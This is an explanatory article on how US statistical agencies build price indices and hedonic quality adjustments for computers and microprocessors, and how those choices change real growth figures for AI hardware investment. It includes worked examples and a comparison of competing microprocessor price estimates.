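# How national statistics measure the price of computing and AI hardware, and what that does to growth forecasts

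## What a price index does to a figure for AI spending

A price index tracks the price of a fixed kind of product over time and is set to 100 in a base period. If the index for office chairs is 112, the same chair costs 12% more than it did in the base period. The best-known price indices are used to calculate monthly inflation figures. Economists also divide spending by a price index to find out how much people actually bought. An index used this way is called a deflator.

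A price index is needed because spending mixes price with quantity. A firm that pays 20% more for computers this year may have bought 20% more computers, the same computers at prices 20% higher, or something in between. Nominal figures measure spending at the prices of the time, so they don't distinguish these cases. Real figures remove the effect of price changes. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, can be measured either way, and newspaper reports of economic growth nearly always use real GDP. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), the US government began publishing real measures in the early 1950s, when it had been worried about inflation since the war and wanted to follow trends in productivity and living standards.

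The third quarter of 2026 shows how much real growth and growth in dollars can differ for AI hardware. The US economy grew at a 3.4% annual rate (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026), and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Prices of that equipment rose at a 13.1% rate, according to economist Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). The 37.4% appears among real growth rates, and if it is real too, spending in dollars grew at about 55% a year (1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554). Lichtenberg's *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (2026) nevertheless gave the 37.4% as the growth of AI equipment spending, which most readers would take to mean dollars. These are October's first estimates. The second estimates, in late November,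 raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026).

### From dollars to a quantity

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the part of the US Commerce Department that compiles GDP, first estimates spending in current dollars. It has no complete list of who bought which server, so it works from the supply side. *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives a simplified example in which American factories ship $100 of equipment. BEA adds $40 of imports and subtracts $10 of exports, $5 of government purchases and $5 that went into inventories, which leaves $120. Businesses used up $30 of this in current production and consumers bought $20, so the remaining $70 is business investment. Adding $15 of transport costs and dealers' margins brings it to $85 at the prices buyers paid. The quarterly estimates are rougher. According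 to *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), those for equipment don't adjust for changes in inventories, so a server still in a distributor's warehouse can count as investment for a while.

Next comes the division:

real quantity = nominal spending ÷ (price index ÷ 100)

If spending is $14 and the price index is 112, the same purchases would have cost $12.50 at base-period prices.

Suppose American firms spent $100 billion on servers last year and $150 billion this year. Nominal spending has risen 50%. If the price index for servers stayed at 100, real investment has also risen 50%. If the index fell from 100 to 70, this year's servers would have cost $214 billion at last year's prices (150 ÷ 0.7), so real investment has risen 114%. The invoices are the same in both cases, so they can't settle which figure is right. That depends on how many of last year's servers one of this year's servers is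 worth.

| Change in the server price index | Change in real investment when spending rises 50% |
|---|---|
| +20% | +25% |
| 0 | +50% |
| −10% | +67% |
| −30% | +114% |
| −40% | +150% |

A ten-point error in the price index distorts real growth more for products whose prices fall faster. In the table, moving from a flat index to a 10% fall changes real growth by 17 points, while moving from a 30% fall to a 40% fall changes it by 36 points.

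Both the flat case and the steep one are plausible. The official index for servers and other multi-user computers was 100 in February 2023 and 99.8 in December 2025, according to *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Research on earlier machines found steep falls. *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collects studies which found that quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by 21% to 27% a year over various periods between 1951 and 1984, and one which found that personal computer prices fell by 28% a year on the same basis.

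### Who measures what

In the United States, BEA measures nominal GDP, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the Labor Department, produces most of the price indices. *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* (Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, 2017), written by five officials of the two agencies, explains this division of work. BLS publishes three families of index. The Consumer Price Index covers what urban households pay, the Producer Price Index (PPI) covers the selling prices that domestic producers receive, and the import and export price indices cover trade with other countries. Firms take part voluntarily, and on average no more than 20 days pass between collecting a price and publishing the index.

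The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) then chooses among these indices and combines them. For business investment in computers, it lists producer price indices for servers, laptops, desktops, storage devices, terminals and other peripherals, and import price indices for computers, storage, displays and printers. BEA therefore uses different indices to adjust the prices of a server assembled in Texas and an identical one assembled abroad, even though both count toward the same line of GDP. This matters for the AI build-out because so much of the hardware is imported. Rainey reports that imports of computer chips surged in the third quarter.

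BEA built its first quality-adjusted computer price indices with IBM and brought them into GDP in December 1985 (Strassner and Wasshausen 2021, *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*). For the years before 1969, it held the computer deflator constant, as if prices had not fallen. BLS began publishing quality-adjusted producer price indices for computers in 1991, and these gradually replaced BEA's own. BEA still uses other sources for some equipment. Its price index for data-networking equipment, which every large data centre needs, comes from the Federal Reserve Board.

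Dividing spending on one product by a price index is simple, but adding up different products is harder because each needs a weight, and the natural weights, their prices, keep changing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) illustrates this with fruit. In year 1, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In year 2, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. The quantity of fruit grew 20% measured at year 1 prices, but 6% at year 2 prices. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 12.7% growth. It does the same for every pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the changes together into a chain.

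Statisticians calculate chained dollars by applying that chain to spending in a reference year, which is 2017 for the figures here. If firms spent $200 on a product in 2017 and its chained quantity rose 15% by 2020, the 2020 figure is $230 in chained 2017 dollars. When a product's price has fallen as far as that of computers, its chained-dollar level exaggerates its weight in the economy, so its contribution to GDP growth has to be calculated separately.

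### Why computing is the hard case

The usual way to build a price index is to compare like with like. In a matched-model index, the statistician compares each product's price only with the same product's earlier price, so that any change must be a change in price alone. Groshen and colleagues call the method the cornerstone of price measurement at BLS. It does not require the same goods to stay on sale for ever. Between December 2013 and November 2014, BLS found a match for 73% of the items in the Consumer Price Index. Another 22% were missing only for the time being, like swimwear in Milwaukee in December, and 5% had gone for good. BLS could replace three-fifths of the vanished items with something very similar, which left about 2% of the total in need of a quality adjustment, meaning that staff had to remove from the price change the part that reflected a better or worse product. (No such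 count exists for producer or import prices.)

Computer models are replaced quickly, and the new model tends to be better at the same price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares two desktop computers that each sold for $1,200. The one from 2004 might have had 1 gigabyte of memory, a 60-gigabyte hard drive and a bulky 15-inch monitor. The one from 2010 could easily have had 8 gigabytes of memory, a 700-gigabyte hard drive and a flat 21-inch screen. An index that showed no price change between them would be badly wrong because it would ignore the improvement in quality.

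A matched-model index can miss a fall in the cost of computing even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a maker sells a server for $10,000, then replaces it with one that does twice the work for the same price. Neither model's price changes while it is on sale. To join the two series, BLS can use what it calls the overlap method, which uses the ratio of the two models' prices at the same moment to measure the difference in their quality. Here that ratio is one, so the measured difference in quality is zero, and the index stays at 100 although the cost of a given amount of computing has halved.

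If the maker cuts the old model's price when its successor appears, say to $5,000, the matched comparison correctly records a 50% fall. The method therefore depends on old models staying on sale long enough for their prices to adjust. If a maker withdraws the old model at once, BLS has no such price to collect, and a maker that can sell every machine it produces has little reason to cut its price.

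BEA's price index for business investment in computers and peripherals, with 2017 as 100, stands at about 814,000 for 1959 in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). Taken at face value, this means a million dollars spent on computers in 1959 bought what $123 would have bought in 2017. BEA later spliced on the early part of the series from several independent studies, and its last digits are unreliable, but prices clearly fell. The fall then stopped, and the index rose 6%, from 97.8 in 2021 to 103.7 in 2025 (FRED), while firms were buying AI hardware at a growing pace.

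### Scarcity and quality at the same time

That flat stretch has two possible explanations. Buyers competing for too few chips may have bid prices up enough to cancel out the gains from better hardware. Or performance per dollar may have kept improving as fast as ever, and the indices missed part of the improvement. Both may have contributed, in unknown proportions.

A price index has to net price rises caused by scarcity, where the buyer pays more for the same thing, against quality improvements, where the buyer gets more for each dollar. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of a server from $10,000 to $12,000 while the new model does 50% more work than the old one. The server's price has risen 20%, but the price of a given amount of work has fallen 20%, because 1.2 ÷ 1.5 is 0.8. If the new model does only 10% more work, the price of a given amount of work rises about 9%.

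The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the example of a nail to explain its standard method for separating quality changes from price changes. A producer replaces a plain steel nail priced at $1.25 with a galvanised one at $2.00, a rise of 60%. The producer tells BLS that galvanising adds 50 cents to the cost of each nail. BLS treats that 50 cents as a quality improvement and subtracts it from the new price, then compares $1.50 with $1.25 and records a price rise of 20%.

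This approach works for the nail because the producer can say what the improvement cost. A new generation of computing hardware may do far more while costing about the same to make, and BLS judged that the approach was unlikely to capture the pace of change. For computers it turned to hedonic regression, which estimates statistically how much each characteristic of a product adds to its price.

In 2026 the effect of scarcity on prices became clear. BEA's index for computer investment rose from 104.3 in the last quarter of 2025 to 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026 (FRED), an increase more than half as large as that of the previous four years combined. The BLS index for desktop computers and workstations rose from 107.1 in June to 127.1 in July and was still at that level in October (FRED, *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, 2026). Baker links the third-quarter rise in computer prices to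 rapidly rising demand for chips.

None of this settles how much quality improvement the indices miss. If, as an illustration, the machines firms bought were improving by 20% a year in ways the indices did not catch, the reported 13.1% price rise would really be a fall of about 6% (1.131 ÷ 1.2), and real investment would have grown at 65% instead of 37.4%. Dollar spending would have grown at an annual rate of about 55% in either case. Missed improvements are easiest to overlook during a shortage, because a reader who sees only that prices are rising could easily conclude that quality adjustment no longer matters.

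Judging the speed of the AI build-out from these figures therefore starts with the price index, since every real quantity depends on it. Building an index means deciding what counts as the same product, and the result needs checking against other evidence on what buyers got for their money. Any remaining error passes into GDP, where imports can offset some of it, and into productivity, which BLS calculates partly from GDP. A rate like 37.4% is usable as a sign of faster growth only after the likely size and direction of that error have been estimated.

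## Building a quality-adjusted index step by step

Each month BLS asks producers for the current prices of about 50,000 items, according to *Producer Price Indexes*, a chapter of its methods handbook. Every item has a written description covering the product, the type of buyer, the quantity and any contract terms, and producers check each month whether it still fits. If it doesn't, an analyst who covers that industry contacts the firm and decides whether the change could affect the price. According to BLS's 2013 guide, *Quality Adjustment in the Producer Price Index*, a new model number on an unchanged product doesn't count as such a change, but replacing a suitcase's vinyl trim with leather does, as does switching from a contract for 100 desks to the sale of one.

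BLS keeps a base price for each item, initially the price in the first month of collection, and calculates the index from the ratio of the current price to the base price. To adjust for quality, the analyst changes the base price. Suppose a pine-topped table had a base price of $150 and sold for $175 last month. The maker switches to oak, charges $200 and tells BLS that the oak adds $20 to the cost. As with the galvanised nail, the analyst subtracts this cost to estimate that the pine table would sell for $180 now, then multiplies the base price by 200 ÷ 180 to get $166.67. The ratio rises from 175 ÷ 150 = 1.167 last month to 200 ÷ 166.67 = 1.200 now, an increase of about 3%. Without the adjustment, the increase would have been 14%.

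The arithmetic is much the same in every case, but analysts use different methods to estimate the $180, the price at which the old product would have sold this month if it were still on sale.

### Estimating the missing price

If the old and new products are practically the same, the analyst compares their prices directly, and the whole difference goes into the index. *Quality Adjustment in the BLS Price Programs* (Sawyer, Schneider and Watkins, 2021) reports that 4.3% of the consumer items priced in 2020 were replacements. On average across five groups of goods and services, BLS staff compared 33% of these replacements directly, adjusted 20% for quality and judged 47% not comparable.

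*Treatment of Quality Change*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's 2004 manual on producer prices, warns that direct comparison can bias an index upward if it ignores one small improvement after another. Analysts may also never hear of an improvement, because reporting it only makes work for the firm, which then has to estimate what the improvement cost.

Overlap pricing treats the price gap between two products as the difference in their quality, and it requires a month in which both were on sale. In a BLS example, a firm replaces a $3,200 hot tub with a $4,600 one that has more features and has been on the market for several months. The index does not change at the switch, whereas comparing the two prices directly would have produced a 44% rise.

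This is sound if buyers could choose freely between the two tubs while both were selling normally, since few people would pay $1,400 extra for features they valued at less. But makers often discount an old model to clear it out, or launch a new one at a high price for buyers in a hurry. Firms also tend to keep reporting a product until it disappears, so the overlap often falls during the clearance, and the IMF advises switching earlier. The price gap also stops measuring quality when supply is rationed and buyers can't get as much as they want at the lower price. A new chip that sells out at its list price is probably worth more, relative to the old one, than the ratio of list prices implies.

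BLS usually prefers the producer's own estimate of what the change cost, as with the oak table. The assumption is that the cost of making a product rises in proportion to its quality. The IMF ranks this method below overlap pricing and hedonic regression, partly because it works only if the firm makes the product independently of its other output, and statisticians can rarely check whether it does.

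The method can give contradictory answers for computer chips, which can get better without costing more to make. The IMF uses a 1999 example from Holdway, in which a 66 megahertz (MHz) chip cost $230 when its maker withdrew it and a 90 MHz chip cost $247 in the same month, 7.4% more. Suppose the extra speed costs $50 to produce with the latest manufacturing process and would have cost $100 with the older one. The maker could truthfully report either figure. Subtracting $50 from the new chip's price gives a quality-adjusted price fall of 14.3%, because (247 − 50) ÷ 230 = 0.857. Adding $100 to the old chip's price gives a fall of 25.2%, because 247 ÷ (230 + 100) = 0.748.

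When the producer has no cost estimate and the two products were never on sale together, the analyst can assume that the old product's price would have moved like the average price of similar items. BLS gives the example of a firm that replaces a $42 clock radio with a $64 music-player dock. If the prices of similar items rose 2% that month, the analyst imputes a 2% price rise and counts the rest of the $22 difference as quality.

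The error from imputation is easy to write down:

error = share of items replaced × (price change of items that stayed − quality-adjusted price change of items replaced)

If a quarter of the items turn over, the prices of the others stay flat, and the true price of the replaced ones falls 20%, the index ends up 5 points too high. If replaced and unchanged items have the same price change, there is no bias however many items turn over, but the changes often differ. In a study of 1995 consumer prices that the IMF cites, Moulton and Moses found an average price change of 0.12% for unchanged items and 2.66% for replacements after quality adjustment. Firms were evidently raising prices when they changed products, which would make the index too low. For personal computers the index tends to be too high, because new models usually offer more capability at the same price or less.

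### Putting a regression to work

A hedonic regression needs data on many products at once. For consumer prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) wants at least 100 observations with enough variety, according to Sawyer and colleagues. Producer price samples are usually too small for that, so for one desktop model BLS collected 2,022 configurations and their prices from manufacturers' websites.

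For computers, BLS gets prices from the makers and uses the regression only to value a changed characteristic. If a maker upgrades a $1,000 desktop from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes of memory, leaves the price unchanged and can't say what the upgrade cost, BLS uses the regression's estimate of $25.77 per gigabyte. The upgrade is then worth $38.66, so the quality-adjusted price falls about 3.9%.

For microprocessors BLS uses a time-dummy model, which measures the price change directly. It pools the products on sale in two periods and fits one equation:

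log(price) = a + Δ × D + b₁ × log(characteristic 1) + b₂ × log(characteristic 2) + … + residual

D is 0 for prices from period 1 and 1 for prices from period 2. Each b is roughly the percentage by which price rises when a characteristic rises 1%. Δ, the time-dummy coefficient, is the change in log price between the periods after controlling for the characteristics. Products that enter or leave the market are included in the periods when they were on sale, so nobody has to decide which new chip replaces which old one.

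Because Δ is a difference between natural logarithms, e^Δ is a ratio of prices and the price change is e^Δ − 1. In the example from Sawyer and colleagues, a coefficient of −0.02 means a fall of 1.98%. The gap between the coefficient and the percentage change widens as the coefficient gets larger, so a coefficient of −0.262 means a fall of about 23%.

With the data for January 2024, BLS added a correction, which BLS's *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* sets out. For each period, the statistician raises e to the power of every product's residual and takes the mean, τ. The price change becomes:

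e^Δ × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

A regression on log prices estimates the average log price, and converting that back into dollars gives less than the average dollar price. The shortfall grows with the scatter of prices around the fitted line. If the scatter is the same in both periods, the shortfalls cancel and τ₂ ÷ τ₁ is 1. If prices scatter more in period 2, the ratio exceeds 1 and the measured price fall is smaller.

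The correction can matter. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, studied Intel microprocessors in the third and fourth quarters of 2017. Their time-dummy coefficient was −0.026, or a fall of 2.6%, while the index change they report with the bias term is a fall of 1.7%. (Their paper prints the formula with a plus sign in front of the ratio. The BLS notice multiplies.)

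Hedonic imputation drops the requirement that a characteristic be worth the same in both periods. The statistician runs a separate regression for each period, uses each to predict the price of every product, and averages the ratios of the two predicted prices. This suits markets where the value of a characteristic shifts quickly, but as the IMF points out, it may make little sense to ask what a modern product would have cost before anyone could build it.

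*Hedonic Imputation versus Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes* (Diewert, Heravi and Silver, 2008) formally analyses why the two approaches can disagree, using desktop computers as an illustration. Imputation can do worse with small samples, though it looks safer in theory because it imposes fewer restrictions. Adams and Sawyer simulated a large population of chips modelled on Intel's and repeatedly drew small samples from it. Even when they took the imputation index for the whole population as the right answer, the time-dummy index from a small sample came closer to it, with a typical error of 1.15 percentage points against 1.45 for imputation. Imputation uses two regressions, so it has to estimate more coefficients from the same data, and its results vary more from sample to sample.

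### Four chips, worked in full

In period 1 a maker introduces two chips, one with a performance score of 50 at $50 and one with a score of 100 at $100. In period 2 both are still sold at the same prices, and two new chips go on sale, one with a score of 65 at $50 and one with a score of 130 at $100. A buyer with $50 can now get 30% more performance. How much has the price of chips fallen?

| Method | Prices it uses | Price change |
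|---|---|---|
| Matched models | The two old chips in both periods | 0% |
| Pooled time-dummy regression, unweighted | All six prices | −11.3% |
| The same with the bias term | All six prices | −10.6% |
| Hedonic imputation | All four chips, priced in both periods | −12.3% |
| Time-dummy regression on newly introduced chips | Two chips from each period | −23.1% |

The matched-model index shows no change because neither old chip changed price and the new chips, with no earlier price, don't enter the calculation.

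In the pooled regression, the average log price is the same in both periods. The average log of performance is 0.131 higher in period 2, because half of that period's chips are 30% faster and half of log(1.3), which is 0.262, is 0.131. The estimated slope is 0.913, so 1% more performance goes with a 0.91% higher price. The time-dummy coefficient is whatever change in log price remains after the gain in performance:

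Δ = 0 − 0.913 × 0.131 = −0.120, and e^−0.120 − 1 = −11.3%

The slope is below 1 because chips scoring 50 and 65 both sell for $50 in period 2, which flattens the fitted line. This also spreads prices around the line, so the bias term reduces the fall to 10.6%. In effect, the regression averages a zero price change for the old chips with a 23% fall in the price of the same performance from the new chips.

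For hedonic imputation, the period 1 regression gives a price of exactly $1 per point of performance, so the new chips would have cost $65 and $130 in period 1. They sell for $50 and $100 in period 2, which is 23.1% less, and the old chips' prices do not change. The geometric mean of the four changes is −12.3%. A version that prices only the two old chips, using the period 2 regression, gives −10.8%. The IMF suggests computing both versions and being wary of either if they differ a lot.

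Restricting the regression to newly introduced chips leaves two chips at $1 per point in period 1 and two at 77 cents per point in period 2. Each pair lies exactly on a line with a slope of 1, so there are no residuals and the bias term changes nothing. The coefficient is −0.262, which means the price has fallen 23.1%.

The best answer depends on who is still buying the old chips, which the price list doesn't show. A buyer free to choose would not pay $50 for a score of 50 when the same money buys 65. If the old chips still sell well, perhaps they fit existing machines, have some advantage the score doesn't measure, or actually sell for less than $50. If they hardly sell, they shouldn't get half the weight.

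Sales weights deal with that last possibility. Suppose the statistician weights each chip by its share of the period's sales revenue, gives the two periods equal influence and leaves out the bias term. If the new chips take 20% of revenue in period 2, split evenly between the faster and the slower one, the regression gives −4.9%. At 50% it gives −11.5%, and at 80% it gives −18.2%. As the old chips' share goes to zero, the result approaches −23.1%. The matched-model index is zero whatever the weights, because both of the price changes it averages are zero.

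When a regression is used only to value the quality change, the risk is instead that its coefficients are out of date. Suppose the firm that reports prices to BLS replaces the chip scoring 50 with the one scoring 65. Overlap pricing gives a 0% change, since both cost $50 when the new one arrives. The period 1 regression values the extra 15 points at $15, so the quality-adjusted price change is (50 − 15) ÷ 50 − 1, a fall of 30%. But by then a point costs only 77 cents on the new chips, which makes the improvement worth $11.54 and the fall 23.1%. When the price of performance is dropping quickly, last period's coefficients overstate the value of the improvement. BLS may update its models as often as every quarter for products whose characteristics change fast.

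### What to ask about a published index

The example assumes that everyone agrees on what performance is, but for real products whoever compiles the index has to choose which characteristics to include. An improvement that none of them captures is counted as a price change. Adams and Sawyer used eight characteristics, including core count, on-chip memory and a benchmark score. When they added an indicator for chips in their first quarter on sale, its coefficient was −0.315, which means that new chips in late 2017 cost 27% less than continuing chips with the same recorded characteristics. They read this as a sign that the new chips were better in ways the eight characteristics missed. Much of the argument over microprocessor prices is about which measure of performance to use.

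The choice of sample matters as much. BLS leaves chips more than 15 months old out of its microprocessor regression, which puts its method between the pooled and the new-chips-only rows of the table. An index that follows only matched products can lose most of its sample. The IMF describes how Koskimäki and Vartia tried to match personal computer prices in Finland. Of 83 models priced in spring, 55 were still on sale in summer and 16 in autumn, and those 16 had slower processors than the rest of the autumn range. Their prices had hardly changed in six months, while a hedonic regression on all the models showed a fall of about 10%.

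Errors from missing prices can accumulate over time. Dulberger found that computer processor prices fell about 90% between 1972 and 1984 when measured with a time-dummy index, but 67% with a matched-model index that had no estimates for missing prices. The matched-model index therefore ended more than three times as high.

An outsider should also find out how much weight each product gets. BLS updates item weights only when it draws a new sample of producers. An ordinary, unweighted regression gives a chip that sells a thousand units the same influence as one that sells a million. The IMF calls the lack of weights a serious disadvantage and recommends weighting by sales value rather than units sold.

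Pooling several years gives a regression more data but assumes that a gigabyte of memory is worth the same throughout. Comparing neighbouring periods and multiplying the changes into a chain allows that value to change but leaves fewer observations for each estimate. For computers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran its regressions on one period at a time because the machines' characteristics changed too fast to pool several periods.

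Finally, the result depends on whether the prices are list prices or what buyers actually paid. The IMF stresses the need for transaction prices, but detailed characteristics are easiest to find alongside list prices. Adams and Sawyer used Intel's published prices for orders of 1,000 chips, and none of the 79 continuing chips changed price between the third and fourth quarters of 2017. Discounts could have changed without showing up in this data. In the four-chip example, suppose the maker had sold the old chips in period 2 for $38.46 and $76.92 while still listing them at $50 and $100. With the discounted prices in the data, every chip in period 2 costs 77 cents per point, and every method in the table gives −23.1%, including the matched-model index.

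## Choosing the quality measure: the case of microprocessors

The BLS producer price index for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, fell by an average of 38% a year from 2000 to 2009 and 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. Taken at face value, this means that progress in the chips behind decades of cheaper computing had almost stopped. Economists inside and outside the government have argued about how much of the slowdown was real. Their estimates of the annual price fall between 2009 and 2013 range from about 9% to 45%, compared with 6% or 7% in the official index. They used much the same chips and the same published prices, and most of the gap comes from how they measured quality.

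### When old chips stopped getting cheaper

In the early 2000s Intel, the dominant maker, almost always cut the prices of its existing chips when it introduced faster ones. A matched-model index works well in such a market because it captures those cuts.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut list prices within a year of launch for all the desktop chips it launched in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 60% of those launched between 2004 and 2009 and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. The quarterly counts in Adams and Sawyer show that no chip that stayed on sale changed price between the second quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2018, while 79 chips arrived and 95 left. A matched-model index of those chips would have stayed flat for almost three years.

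The chips kept improving while their prices stayed the same. Intel launched the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in early 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. Both had four cores (the units that carry out instructions), the same amount of on-chip memory and the same power rating, but the newer chip's base speed was 11% higher. Adams and Sawyer also tracked scores from PassMark, a company whose software times chips on a set of computing tasks. The average score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, so the cost of a PassMark point at that price level fell by about 10% a year.

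Nobody outside Intel knows why list prices stopped moving. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Intel may have held its actual prices up to earn more from older chips, or may have continued giving large customers discounts that no longer showed in the price list. They cite a report that Intel's rebates to the computer maker Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. The economist Kenneth Flamm found no break after 2006 in the relationship between Intel's list prices and prices in online shops, which suggests that small buyers paid close to list price. But retail accounts for only about a fifth of Intel's sales by volume, and large computer makers may have paid much less.

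A matched-model index misses the price fall under both explanations, because buyers gained either from new chips or from discounts that the data didn't record.

### One benchmark and a 42% fall

Byrne and colleagues had reasons to doubt the official slowdown before they ran any regression. They measured performance with scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that sets benchmark tests for computers. These scores rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. In the last period, clock speed, the rate at which a chip steps through its basic operations, had stalled because faster chips ran too hot, but Intel kept performance rising by putting several cores on each chip and improving their design.

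List prices of newly launched chips were meanwhile falling by 11% a year. If the new chips were also better, their quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster than that. But the 11% covers only chips with a SPEC score, which were initially more expensive than the rest. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of chips without a score fell from $198 to $170. Weighting the two groups by the number of chips in each gives a fall from about $365 to $189, or roughly 7% a year. The same reasoning then implies only that quality-adjusted prices fell by more than about 7% a year.

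Their price index uses Intel's wholesale list prices from 2000 to 2013 for the 177 desktop chips that had a SPEC score, about half of the total. They ran a time-dummy regression for each pair of adjacent years, with the SPEC score as the only quality variable. They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip because hidden discounts probably grow as a chip ages, and because sales of old chips dwindle and Intel doesn't publish the figures needed to weight prices by sales.

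They also ran the regressions on all prices, and again with seven technical characteristics (clock speed, cores, memory and so on) in place of the benchmark. The average annual price changes were:

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
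| Technical characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All the methods gave similar results while Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips and clock speed was still rising along with performance. Once both trends had ended, the choice of quality measure began to matter. The choice of price sample also mattered, adding 15 percentage points to the 2009–2013 price decline when quality was measured by SPEC score but only 2 points when it was measured by chip characteristics.

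Byrne and colleagues preferred the index in the top row. As a check, they used only each chip's launch price and found an index that fell 47% a year over 2009–2013.

### The same chips measured differently

In 2018 BLS economists published a reconstruction of this work. They built a comparable set of Intel prices, ran the same regression and found that prices fell 45% a year. This was close enough to the original result to confirm that the data matched, and they then changed the quality measure.

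Byrne and colleagues used SPEC's "speed" score, which times one task at a time. SPEC also publishes a "rate" score, which measures how much work a chip gets through when it runs many tasks at once. BLS compared three chips that had almost identical speed scores of 73, 71 and 72, even though they cost $117, $339 and $999. Their rate scores were 132, 183 and 328, mainly because they had two, four and eight cores.

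BLS ran the regression with each score and then with nine quality variables, which included both scores together with cores, memory, power use and graphics. Converting the time-dummy coefficients into percentages gives these price changes:

| Quality measure | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | Annual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed score | −44% | −66% | −38% | −23% | −45% |
| Rate score | −24% | −51% | −27% | −11% | −30% |
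| Nine variables | −12% | −10% | −12% | −1% | −9% |

If a firm spent the same amount on chips every year, its real quantity of chips bought would be 11 times as high in 2013 as in 2009 when quality is measured by the speed score, and 1.4 times as high when it is measured by nine variables.

Much of the disagreement comes from one year, 2010–11, when the speed score implies that prices fell by two-thirds, while the regression with nine variables shows no unusual change. All three estimates show prices falling more slowly by 2012–13, so some of the slowdown in the official index was probably real.

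Byrne and colleagues wrote that using the rate score instead of the speed score gave very similar results, whereas BLS found a 15-point difference. The samples differed. For 2012–13, for example, BLS had 204 price observations and Byrne and colleagues had 118.

The slope of the regression explains why a single benchmark produces such steep price falls. In the BLS version, a 1% higher speed score goes with a price about 2.9% higher, and the regression values improvements over time at the same rate. If the average score rises 20% in a year while the average price stays the same, a slope of 2.9 implies that the new chips are worth 70% more and that the quality-adjusted price has fallen 41%. With a slope of 1, the fall would be 17%.

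A slope that steep is reasonable if buyers pay 2.9% more for 1% more speed. It is too steep if faster chips also tend to have other features buyers pay for, such as extra cores and memory, because a regression with speed as its only quality variable attributes the whole premium to speed. BLS had good evidence of this omitted variable bias. Adding the other variables made the coefficient on speed negative, and statistical tests strongly rejected the speed-only model in every pair of years.

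BLS then ran a regression for each of the 512 combinations of the nine variables. On average, prices fell 14% a year in these regressions. The regression with only the speed score showed the steepest fall, and just one other came close. A few showed prices rising.

### Performance or characteristics

BLS bases its case partly on how well each quality measure explains prices. The speed score alone explained 65% of the variation in prices, the rate score 84% and the nine variables 96%. BLS also cited a hardware reviewer's tests, which found that the performance of Intel's chips rose by a total of about 25% between 2011 and 2015. That is hard to reconcile with prices falling 42% a year, although the tests mostly cover the years after the steepest estimated falls.

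A model that fits well explains why some chips cost more than others at a given time, but it may still fail to separate price from quality correctly when every chip improves. The average of the 512 regressions isn't especially reliable either, since most of them leave out variables that matter, as the speed-only model does. The regressions do show how much the result depends on which variables are included, which was the BLS economists' main point.

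Byrne and colleagues argue that buyers pay for what a chip does, and that cores and clock speed are only how it does it. Because designs change, a list of technical characteristics that tracked performance well in 2000 may miss most of the progress ten years later. To check this, they calculated the quality improvement implied by each of their regressions. In the regression that used the SPEC score, quality rose every year. In the one that used technical characteristics, it rose slowly from 2004 to 2010 and not at all from 2010 to 2013, much as clock speed did. The characteristics index can be right only if chips barely improved or buyers placed little value on the improvement.

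Earlier work on whole computers supports their position. In a study of desktop PC prices, Benkard and Bajari found that leaving out the processor's benchmark score caused a large bias in a standard hedonic index.

The BLS regression with nine variables strengthens this objection, because it can count a better chip as slightly worse. Suppose Intel improves the design of its cores, so that a new chip scores 10% higher on both SPEC tests with the same number of cores, clock speed, memory and power use as before. Buyers are clearly better off, but the coefficients on the two scores nearly cancel out (−2.1 and +2.0 for 2010–11, for example), and in three of the four pairs of years their sum is negative. The regression attributes almost all differences in quality to the physical characteristics, so it misses an improvement that shows up only in performance.

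Byrne and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined the SPEC score with technical characteristics. The coefficient on the score was positive and significant in a little under half of their regressions, insignificant in about half, and negative and significant in two. The score and the characteristics are so closely correlated that a few hundred prices are not enough to separate their effects reliably.

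A single-core benchmark probably overstates the price fall, because it attributes to speed the value of other features that improve alongside it. Using nine overlapping variables probably understates the fall, because they can hide real gains in performance. A fall of between 9% and 30% a year for 2009–2013 seems more likely than 45%. Even 30% may be too steep, because the rate score leaves out features such as built-in graphics.

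### What BLS adopted

BLS accepted that its matched-model index had a problem and adopted the time-dummy approach, but not the single benchmark. It had to re-estimate the model every quarter and needed scores for cheap chips, many of which SPEC had never tested, so it used PassMark instead. It set its 15-month age limit partly because Intel guarantees that some chips for business customers will stay available that long.

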